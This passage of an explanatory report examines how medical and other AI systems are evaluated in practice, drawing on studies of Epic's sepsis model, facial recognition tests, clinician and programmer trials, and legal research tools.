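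Silent deployment also limits what the hospital can learn. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that it can test accuracy, speed and technical reliability on incoming cases but cannot directly show that the software saves pathologists work. And a hospital that already depends on an alarm can't easily switch it off to test its successor on its own.

Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the scoping review, led by the university's researchers, found huge variation in how teams conduct silent trials and what they measure, along with a lack of clear guidelines. A vendor's claim that its system passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the buyer knows how long the trial lasted, what counted as a correct answer and which measures the team chose before it started.

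### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known local test of a medical AI system examined the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the model at the time. The study counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or if it had a diagnostic code backed by physical signs of inflammation and organ failure. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

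The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Doctors acting without the model had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the sepsis patients it caught.

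Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, criticized this definition as imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but didn't dispute Epic's calculations.

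The basic facts about the Epic Sepsis Model's training data were reassuring. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, gives a total of 405,000 patient encounters, and Healthcare Innovation adds that they came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Fuller disclosure would have helped, because the billing codes and the use of antibiotic orders as an input would have given a careful reader good reason to suspect that the model was partly repeating what doctors already thought. But every buyer would have read the same description, and it would not have shown how well the model performed at a particular hospital. Measured performance depended heavily on the hospital and the method of testing. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the original model produced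 AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic disputed the study, arguing in the statement Jercich quotes that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but it would also have missed more cases than the 67% already missed. It could not have improved the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic also said that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. This is fair, but each of them came with about 37 other alerts, or 6,788 in total. Under the sepsis contract, one early catch is worth 20 unneeded alerts, so the model scores 20 × 183 − 6,788 = −3,128 and clearly fails even before running costs are included.

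Epic's other objection, reported by Tech Brew (2021), was that the study lacked "the required validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". This is a weak defence of the model, since the study was itself a validation and the model did badly in it. It is still sound advice to hospitals, and in giving it Epic concedes that its own figures were never enough.

### The revised model

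Epic released a new version in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and that the new version switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. It can also adjust its parameters to each hospital's historical records, a process known as fine-tuning.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's new sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. The model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had found internally. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. Even so, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were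 still using the old model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
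| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds show why a hospital can't copy another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer.

The last row is easy to overlook. The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and discarded those scores, which excluded the patients who developed sepsis in that hour. At Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity applies to the other 70%, so the alarm gave a usable warning for only about 42% of all patients with sepsis. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory. How fast a laboratory returns a blood count depends on the hospital, and no account of the training data would contain that information.

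This is a strong test of the idea that the right training data guarantee good performance, because each hospital's own past patients had gone into the final version of its model. Performance still varied widely. Wong and colleagues suggest this is partly because Emory and MetroHealth had more cases that began in the emergency department, which seem to be easier to predict, while Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist centres with more complicated patients.

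Results also depend on whether a test evaluates patients or individual predictions. Wong and colleagues judged each stay by the first score to cross the threshold. When they instead judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every correct one. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation*, the new model's AUC was 0.86 by patient but only 0.62 by prediction. The prediction-level figure is more relevant to a nurse who has to respond to individual alerts.

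The new results may be too good, because the researchers tested the new model while it was already sending alerts. Their definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt orders that would help it count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which is reassuring. A silent trial of both versions would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals could not do without the alarm for patient care.

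### What happens at a second site

The drop seen with the original sepsis model is common but far from universal. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 for that model, well below Epic's range. For Epic's model of unplanned readmissions, it found 0.70, close to the 0.73 that Epic had reported. Other recent results are also mixed, and for each we can ask what a reader of the training data would have predicted.

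One model that estimates the risk of delirium, a state of sudden confusion, partly from the text of clinical notes performed almost as well at a second hospital as at the first. Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, summarises a study in which a model from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York was used at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining. The AUC was 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.91 at the second. Morningside's patients were older and differed in race, diagnoses and rates of dementia, so a buyer who compared them with the training data would have worried about a loss of accuracy that hardly occurred. However, the two hospitals belong to one health system and may well write their notes in similar ways. The figure of 0.91 may also be too high. Detected delirium at Morningside rose from 9% to 20% of admissions after the model went live, and if staff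 looked harder at the patients it flagged, they would have found more delirium there than among the others. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, an earlier paper from the first hospital, describes this kind of focused screening.

*Alzheimer's AI Models Face Real World Drop* (Yesil, 2026) describes a test, with mixed results, of two models that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The test used ordinary patients in south London. The first model, which separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, fell from 87.7% to 81.5% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It often misclassified people whose brains had shrunk for other reasons as having Alzheimer's. The second, which also tries to recognise mild impairment, went from 55.3% to 54.6%. Both had been trained on carefully selected research scans, so someone who had seen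 the training data would reasonably have expected both to get worse. The first did, but the second barely changed because it had little accuracy to lose.

The same guess is wrong for a third classifier. In *Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Population-Referenced Brain Volumetric Percentiles*, Shim and Baek (2026) moved their classifier from ADNI, a research collection, to a group of Korean patients, with different scanners and a different population. Its AUC stayed above 0.96, probably because the classifier uses percentiles, which compare a patient's brain volumes with those of a reference population and may carry over between scanners better than raw volumes do.

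In another case, the data alone gave enough reason to distrust the headline result. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* used a public set of brain images with no patient identifiers, so the researchers could not prevent images of the same patient from appearing in both the training and test sets. Their own audit found that 91% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. The network's accuracy on an outside collection was 71%. A buyer who read about the missing identifiers in a datasheet would have had reason to ignore the internal score, but could not have learned from it that the outside accuracy would be 71%.

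Sometimes the training data correctly show which site will be harder. Researchers in Marburg built a detector for hippocampal sclerosis, a scarring of the brain that can cause epilepsy. *Automatic detection of hippocampal sclerosis in patients with epilepsy* reports that the detector was 89% accurate on a group from Berlin and 95% accurate on another outside group. Some of the Berlin scans covered only part of the brain, and the training set had no such scans. Someone who compared the scans with the training data would have been right to worry more about Berlin, but could not have known that the detector would still get 89% right there. The two results are also close enough that the difference could be partly chance.

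A review of models that predict hypothermia during surgery is broader but harder to interpret. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the review pooled 28 studies with 60,796 patients and found an average AUC of 0.84 in internal validation and 0.76 in external validation. These averages come from different sets of models, so the gap between them doesn't show how much any one model's performance fell. Most of the models were built from a single hospital's past records, and many used measurements taken during an operation to predict hypothermia in that same operation. A list of inputs would have exposed the second problem immediately, because a surgeon who wants a warning before the operation doesn't have those measurements yet.

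Across these cases, knowledge of the training data was useful for raising suspicions and sometimes explained a failure well, but it was a poor basis for prediction. Anyone relying on it would have expected trouble with the delirium model and the Korean test, where there was little, and could not have predicted the size of the drop in any of the cases.

### Faces in a crowd

Testers outside medicine can sometimes arrange to know the right answers in advance. Police in London and South Wales use software that compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. In 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, tested the software under operational conditions, so the measurements did not come from the vendor or the police. The NPL recruited volunteers, put their photographs on a watchlist and had them walk past the cameras,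 so it knew who should trigger an alert.

NPL published the results in 2023. At a match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers. It would wrongly match about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, and about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. The police choose the size of the watchlist, so their choice affects the number of false alarms. If 60,000 people walked past and ten of them were on the larger list, officers could expect about nine correct alerts and ten false ones. Wanted people might do more than volunteers to avoid the cameras, so the real hit rate could be lower.

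At a match threshold of 0.6, NPL found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups. At slightly lower thresholds, the same software, trained on the same data, wrongly matched Black people significantly more often. The police could not have learned from any description of the training data whether their deployment would treat people equally, because that depended on the threshold, which they controlled.

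An NPL test published in December 2025 covered a different product, which police use to search a national database of custody photographs for a face from a source such as a security camera. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The reassuring result from 2023 applied to one product at one setting, and a police force that assumed it held for facial recognition in general would have been badly wrong.

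### The dispute over external validation

If results vary this much from place to place, a test at another hospital may be of limited use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that such tests have become the final check before deployment but don't deserve that status. Researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the places that will use the model. Many models also rely on how a hospital works, such as who orders which test and when. Youssef and colleagues would want to know how a model that predicts readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

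One proposal is to replace external validation with recurring local validation. Each site would test the model on its own historical data, then in silent mode, and would repeat the tests for as long as the model was in use. The idea comes from the software industry, where engineers routinely test and retrain models that are already running.

Van Calster and colleagues agree with much of this. They hold that no model is ever validated once and for all, and they also recommend local tests. They question journals that demand "an external validation" from every new model, since researchers can respond by reporting one favourable result. But they reach nearly the opposite conclusion about external studies, wanting more of them, at many sites, to measure how much performance varies.

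Relying on local tests alone has serious practical problems. A small hospital with 3,000 stays a year, 3% of them with sepsis, sees 90 sepsis cases a year. It would need nearly three years to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within five percentage points, and by then its first cases would be out of date. In *Beyond One-Time Validation*, Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) propose repeated local testing and fine-tuning, but concede that rare outcomes may leave too little data for it. They add that it works only if hospitals can get the correct answers with reasonable effort, ideally automatically. That condition is hard to meet, since billing codes are automatic but were one cause of the trouble with Epic's first model.

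Youssef and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on data from the silent phase, but the hospital then needs fresh cases to test the fine-tuned model, which takes more time and labelling. The hospital will probably also need the manufacturer's help. Hellmeier and colleagues, most of whom work for a maker of such devices, point out that a hospital can stop using a poor model but usually has neither the access nor the legal standing to change it.

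The most serious drawback of hospitals testing models privately may be the loss of general knowledge, because no single hospital would notice it. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The original sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A cancer centre could learn from this that the model would probably perform poorly there, before spending anything on a trial. If each of the nine hospitals had tested the model privately, their separate results would not have revealed this pattern.

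The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. Suppose earlier studies found that an alarm's sensitivity averages 80% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between them, and a new hospital finds that it catches 20 of 30 local cases, or 67%. The local figure has a standard error of 8.6 points. If each figure is weighted by one divided by its variance, the best estimate for the new hospital is

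(66.7 ÷ 8.6² + 80 ÷ 8²) ÷ (1 ÷ 8.6² + 1 ÷ 8²) = 74%

With 200 catches out of 300, the same calculation gives 68%, because the larger local sample outweighs the results from elsewhere. Studies done elsewhere therefore help a small hospital much more than a large one. Hellmeier and colleagues reason differently but propose a similar split, with at least one external test before a device goes on sale and local tests from then on. The calculation assumes that the new hospital is broadly like the earlier ones. If a children's hospital is the first to try an alarm tested only in adult hospitals, the 80% is a poor starting point, and 30 local cases may be more informative than all the earlier studies together.

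## Testing the system together with the people who use it

A silent trial can show that a sepsis alarm flags the right patients early enough, but those patients benefit only if a nurse sees the alert, believes it and acts on it. One of the alarms considered under the hospital's contract caught 120 patients early, with 1,500 unneeded alerts, and scored 900 against a pass mark of 600. If busy nurses dismiss 40% of its alerts unread, only 72 patients benefit and the alerts that waste nurses' time fall to 900, so the same model scores 20 × 72 − 900 = 540 and fails. If nurses read every alert, but 48 of the 120 early ones reach them too late to matter, those 48 also waste their time and the same model scores 20 × 72 − 1,548 = −108.

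Staff can also trust a model too much. Suppose they use one to help answer a yes-or-no question, and let a be the share of cases the model gets right. Let s be the share of those cases in which the user's final answer is also right, and c the share of the model's mistakes that the user corrects. Then

final accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × c

People who under-use a model reject some of its good advice, while people who over-rely on it accept some of its bad advice. If a model is 95% accurate, and its users end up right in 75% of the cases it gets right and correct half of its mistakes, the final accuracy is about 74%. A model that is only 85% accurate gives 84% if its users end up right in 90% of the cases it gets right and also correct half of its mistakes. A hospital that compared only the models would buy the worse system. Testing a model alone measures its accuracy, but only tests with users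 can measure how often they end up right when the model is right and how often they correct its mistakes. A description of the training data doesn't include either rate.

### Watching people work

The simplest test with users is to watch them and ask questions. In an early example, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses were using Google software that screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Previously, they sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. The software could in principle answer in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90%.

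The system gave no result when a photograph's quality was too low. It had been trained on high-quality images, but the nurses often screened dozens of patients an hour in bad light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads, and one nurse described patients waiting since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

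Rejected images matter because Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. If the country met its goal of screening 60% of them each year, and a fifth of those screened needed a referral because of a bad photograph, each specialist would get 2,700 extra patients a year. An accuracy figure based only on the images the software accepted would not show this extra workload. Someone who knew that the training images were of high quality might have expected the software to reject some clinic photographs, but would have had to visit the clinics to learn how many.

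Observation is good at finding problems that nobody thought to measure, and it can lead to quick repairs. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before any patient had to travel. But observation has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better overall than under the old arrangement. People may also behave differently when someone is watching, and those who dislike a system may avoid it.

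The Thai programme also produced one of the better results for AI in real use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The software gave its results on the spot, and regional specialists checked every image. For disease that threatened sight, the software had a sensitivity of 91%, compared with 85% for the specialists, and both had a specificity of about 95%. The software therefore did about as well in ordinary clinics as laboratory tests had suggested. The comparison is fair in that the software and the specialists read the same images. However, it does not show whether fewer people lost their sight, and the study left out patients whose eyes the nurses could not photograph. A buyer would have needed both studies to learn that the software was accurate but awkward to use.

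### Simulated use

Researchers can also give people invented tasks, with and without the AI system. The researchers know the right answers in advance, and nobody is harmed if a participant gets one wrong.

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, did this with 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which developers routinely report their models' scores. They paid 650 online workers to answer questions on mathematics, physics or morals, some alone and others with help from a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They also put the same questions directly to the models.

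When a model answered in the usual benchmark format, with a single letter, its score differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. Some left out part of the question or phrased it ambiguously. The weaker model made more mistakes, and its users sometimes noticed them. When the models answered freely on their own, GPT-4o scored an average of 25 points higher than the weaker model. Its lead was only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who had first tried the question themselves.

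Chang and colleagues also tried to predict how often people using a chatbot would answer each question correctly, based on how often people alone and the model alone did. The correlation was 0.55 to 0.63, so the two scores together explained 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. Random measurement error accounts for some of the rest, but a buyer still can't work out how well people will do with a chatbot by testing each separately.

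The gap can be much larger in medicine. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and said what might be wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any other source they liked. When the models received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, no better than the group without them. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, but much of it did not come through in their conversations with people.

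Random assignment made the comparison between groups fair, but the situations were invented. Someone with real chest pain knows things that a written description leaves out, and has a stronger reason to keep asking questions. The models were also from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to today's products, but a seller who reports only how the model scores on its own has not shown that the gap has closed.

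Replacing the participants with a second language model that plays the user would be cheaper. Chang and colleagues trained such a model on their participants' conversations, which raised the correlation between its results and those of real users by 22 to 26 points. However, Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients failed to predict the problems that real people had. A hospital using simulated nurses would therefore still need some real nurses to check them against.

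### Before-and-after comparisons and staggered introduction

When a system is tested on real work instead of invented tasks, it is harder to know what would have happened without it. The easiest approach is to compare results before and after the system was introduced. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, introduced computerised reminders for some common conditions in 2019 and 2020. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But Penda was running other improvement programmes at the same time, and the 40% was a national baseline, so it is unclear how much of the rise the reminders caused.

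Bad luck before a system is introduced can also make a useless system look good. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm after an unusually deadly winter will probably see fewer deaths the next year, whether or not the alarm works.

A staggered introduction helps with both problems. The hospital gives the alarm to a few wards at a time, ideally in random order, and compares them with the wards still waiting. Suppose the average delay before antibiotics falls from 6 hours to 5 in the first wards, and from 6 hours to 5.4 in those still waiting. The analysts would attribute only 0.4 hours of the improvement to the alarm, because the delay fell by 0.6 hours without it. Staff may accept this design more readily than a trial in which some wards never get the alarm, and a small team can train the wards in turn.

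A staggered rollout has weaknesses too. Nurses who move to a ward without the alarm bring new habits with them, which makes the alarm look less useful than it is. Wards that start early may get a version with more faults. By the last month, nearly every ward has the alarm, so the analysts have to separate its effect from anything else that changed during the year, and their answer depends on how they model those changes.

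### Two randomised studies in Kenya

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. With enough participants, the groups should differ in little else, so the trial can measure the system's effect, including any harm from people ignoring it or trusting it too much. Researchers usually analyse participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they never used the system, an approach called intention to treat. Otherwise, the most willing users could make the system look better than it is.

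Penda randomly chose which clinicians would see signals from a language-model tool called AI Consult. During a visit, GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes and displays a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. The users are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. From January to April 2025, about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics could see the signals. The tool ran silently for the others, so Penda knew what it would have shown them.

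At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda followed clinicians at work and found that the tool had slowed down because it was handling many requests at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes late, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds, coached its staff to write notes during the visit, and told each clinician how they ranked at resolving warnings. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% among those who could not.

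A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, small enough to be due to chance. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the improvement. That is plausible, but it rests on a before-and-after comparison, and Penda had also repaired the software and revised the model's instructions.

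Other features of the study may have made the tool look better than it was. The doctors judged written notes, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better record-keeping. When two doctors reviewed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

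A second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | Rollout, January to April 2025 | Trial, April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with and without the tool | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
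| Encouragement to use it | Coaching and individual rankings | No added incentives |
| Quality of decisions in the notes | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan both about 1.7 times as high |
| Patients who did badly, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better after eight days | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure |
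| Median visit length, with and without the tool | 16 and 13 minutes | 11 and 11 minutes |

Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant. In the trial, treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The reversal probably reflects where the clinicians worked, since one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

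Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28%. The system may therefore have shown less benefit than it would have if clinicians had followed its advice more often. Another explanation is that most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can do little to change the outcome within 14 days.

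A tool can help in individual cases and still have a small average effect. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who listened to a baby's heart with help from AI Consult and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Such cases show how the tool can help, but measuring how often it helps requires comparing care with and without it.

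Detecting a small effect takes a very large trial. Suppose treatment failure falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985] ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

That makes 21,600 patients in total, if their results are independent. But patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With 91 patients per clinician, as in the Kenyan trial, and a correlation of just 0.01 between their results, the total must be multiplied by 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial would need about 41,000 patients and 450 clinicians, more than four times its actual size. For rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that more than 100,000 patients might be needed.

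### Programmers who felt faster

Trials are easier when each person can work both with and without the system. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For most of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

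The programmers' mistaken belief shows that asking users whether they like software can be a misleading way to evaluate it. All the clinicians who answered Penda's survey said AI Consult improved their care. They may have been right, but the programmers were just as sincere and were wrong. Counting output can also mislead. When Becker's programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length, so a manager who counted lines would have concluded that AI made them more productive.

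An earlier trial had the opposite result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers a set task, which took about 21% less time with AI, though the margin of error was large. They warned that the result might not apply to other tools or later years. Becker and colleagues think their programmers lost time partly because they already knew their projects very well and because the projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and often had to clean up what they did accept. A company whose staff often work on unfamiliar code could reasonably expect a different result.

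Starting in August 2025, the research organisation METR, where Becker and colleagues work, tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and 57 programmers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) regards these figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

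Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the programmer withholds half of the 40, the trial covers 80 tasks and shows a saving of only 12.5%. Randomisation cannot correct this, because the withheld tasks are never randomised. The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

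METR is considering several other designs. Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop participants from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would put off even more of those who rely on AI and would need more participants. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop programmers from withholding tasks, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

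The participants' skill with AI also affects the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps people with chemical and biological tasks, draws on interviews about such trials. Several interviewees said that people given AI often use it less than the researchers expect, while others had seen participants rely on it so much that they forgot they could search the internet. Training only the group given AI might also teach that group something about the subject, so the standard suggests training both groups to use the tools.

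### How long a result stays useful

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Their paper appeared about a year later, when newer models were available. They describe their results as a benchmark for that moment, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

Users change as well. During Penda's rollout, the share of visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the signals, but hardly changed among the others. The clinicians who saw the signals seem to have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. That is good for patients, but it leaves fewer mistakes for the tool to catch, so a test in the second year might find a smaller effect because clinicians had already improved in the first. However, among the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved,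 the rate got worse again towards the end.

Results may not carry over to another workplace either. Penda already had regular clinical audits and staff who could repair slow software within weeks. A clinic with more errors to catch might benefit more from AI Consult, but less if nobody there noticed that the warnings arrived late. Such a clinic could use Penda's experience to decide what to check, starting with whether clinicians write their notes before or after the patient leaves the room.

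A hospital can't run a new trial every time a vendor updates its model. It can quickly measure the new model's accuracy, a, on stored cases, but combining that figure with the old values of s and c can be misleading, because staff may respond differently to the new model. Suppose accuracy rises from 85% to 95%, and the last user test found s = 0.90 and c = 0.50. The formula predicts a final accuracy of 88%. If staff come to trust the better model, so that s rises to 0.98 and c falls to 0.20, the true figure will be 94%. If they remember the old model's mistakes and s falls to 0.80, it will be 79%, lower than the 84% before the update. Testing staff on a few dozen realistic cases, including some chosen because the new model gets them wrong, would give the hospital a rough idea of how s and c have changed.

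## Evaluating a general-purpose model in one application

A company that sells a sepsis alarm at least collects its training data with sepsis in mind. The developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, collects trillions of words on many subjects and rarely publishes a full account of them. The developer also doesn't know how a buyer will use the model, which could be to check contracts or to answer tenants' questions, and the buyer then adds its own parts that change what the model does.

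Suppose a city council licenses a general-purpose model to build an assistant for the tenants of its flats. It adds a prompt describing the assistant's job, a folder of council policies, a tool that looks up rent accounts, and a filter that blocks certain answers. When a tenant asks a question, the software searches the folder and passes the most relevant documents to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If a tenant gets the wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction, the model may have learned something false, or the search may have returned last year's policy. The council therefore has to test the whole application, because the training data shaped only the model.

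Knowing about the training data can still help explain a mistake. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) note that a model may have seen a general legal rule far more often than an exception to it, and may follow the rule even when the retrieved document gives the exception. That would be a good reason for the council to test the model carefully on local rules.

### Testing legal research tools

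Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested three products that answer lawyers' questions by retrieving legal documents: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They also tested GPT-4 without access to any documents. They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or period, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers typed every question into the products' websites and assessed the answers themselves.

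The researchers scored an answer as a hallucination if it contained a factual mistake or cited a source that did not support it. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly sourced. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete. The definition matters because LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", a claim that could be true if every link led to a real case. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

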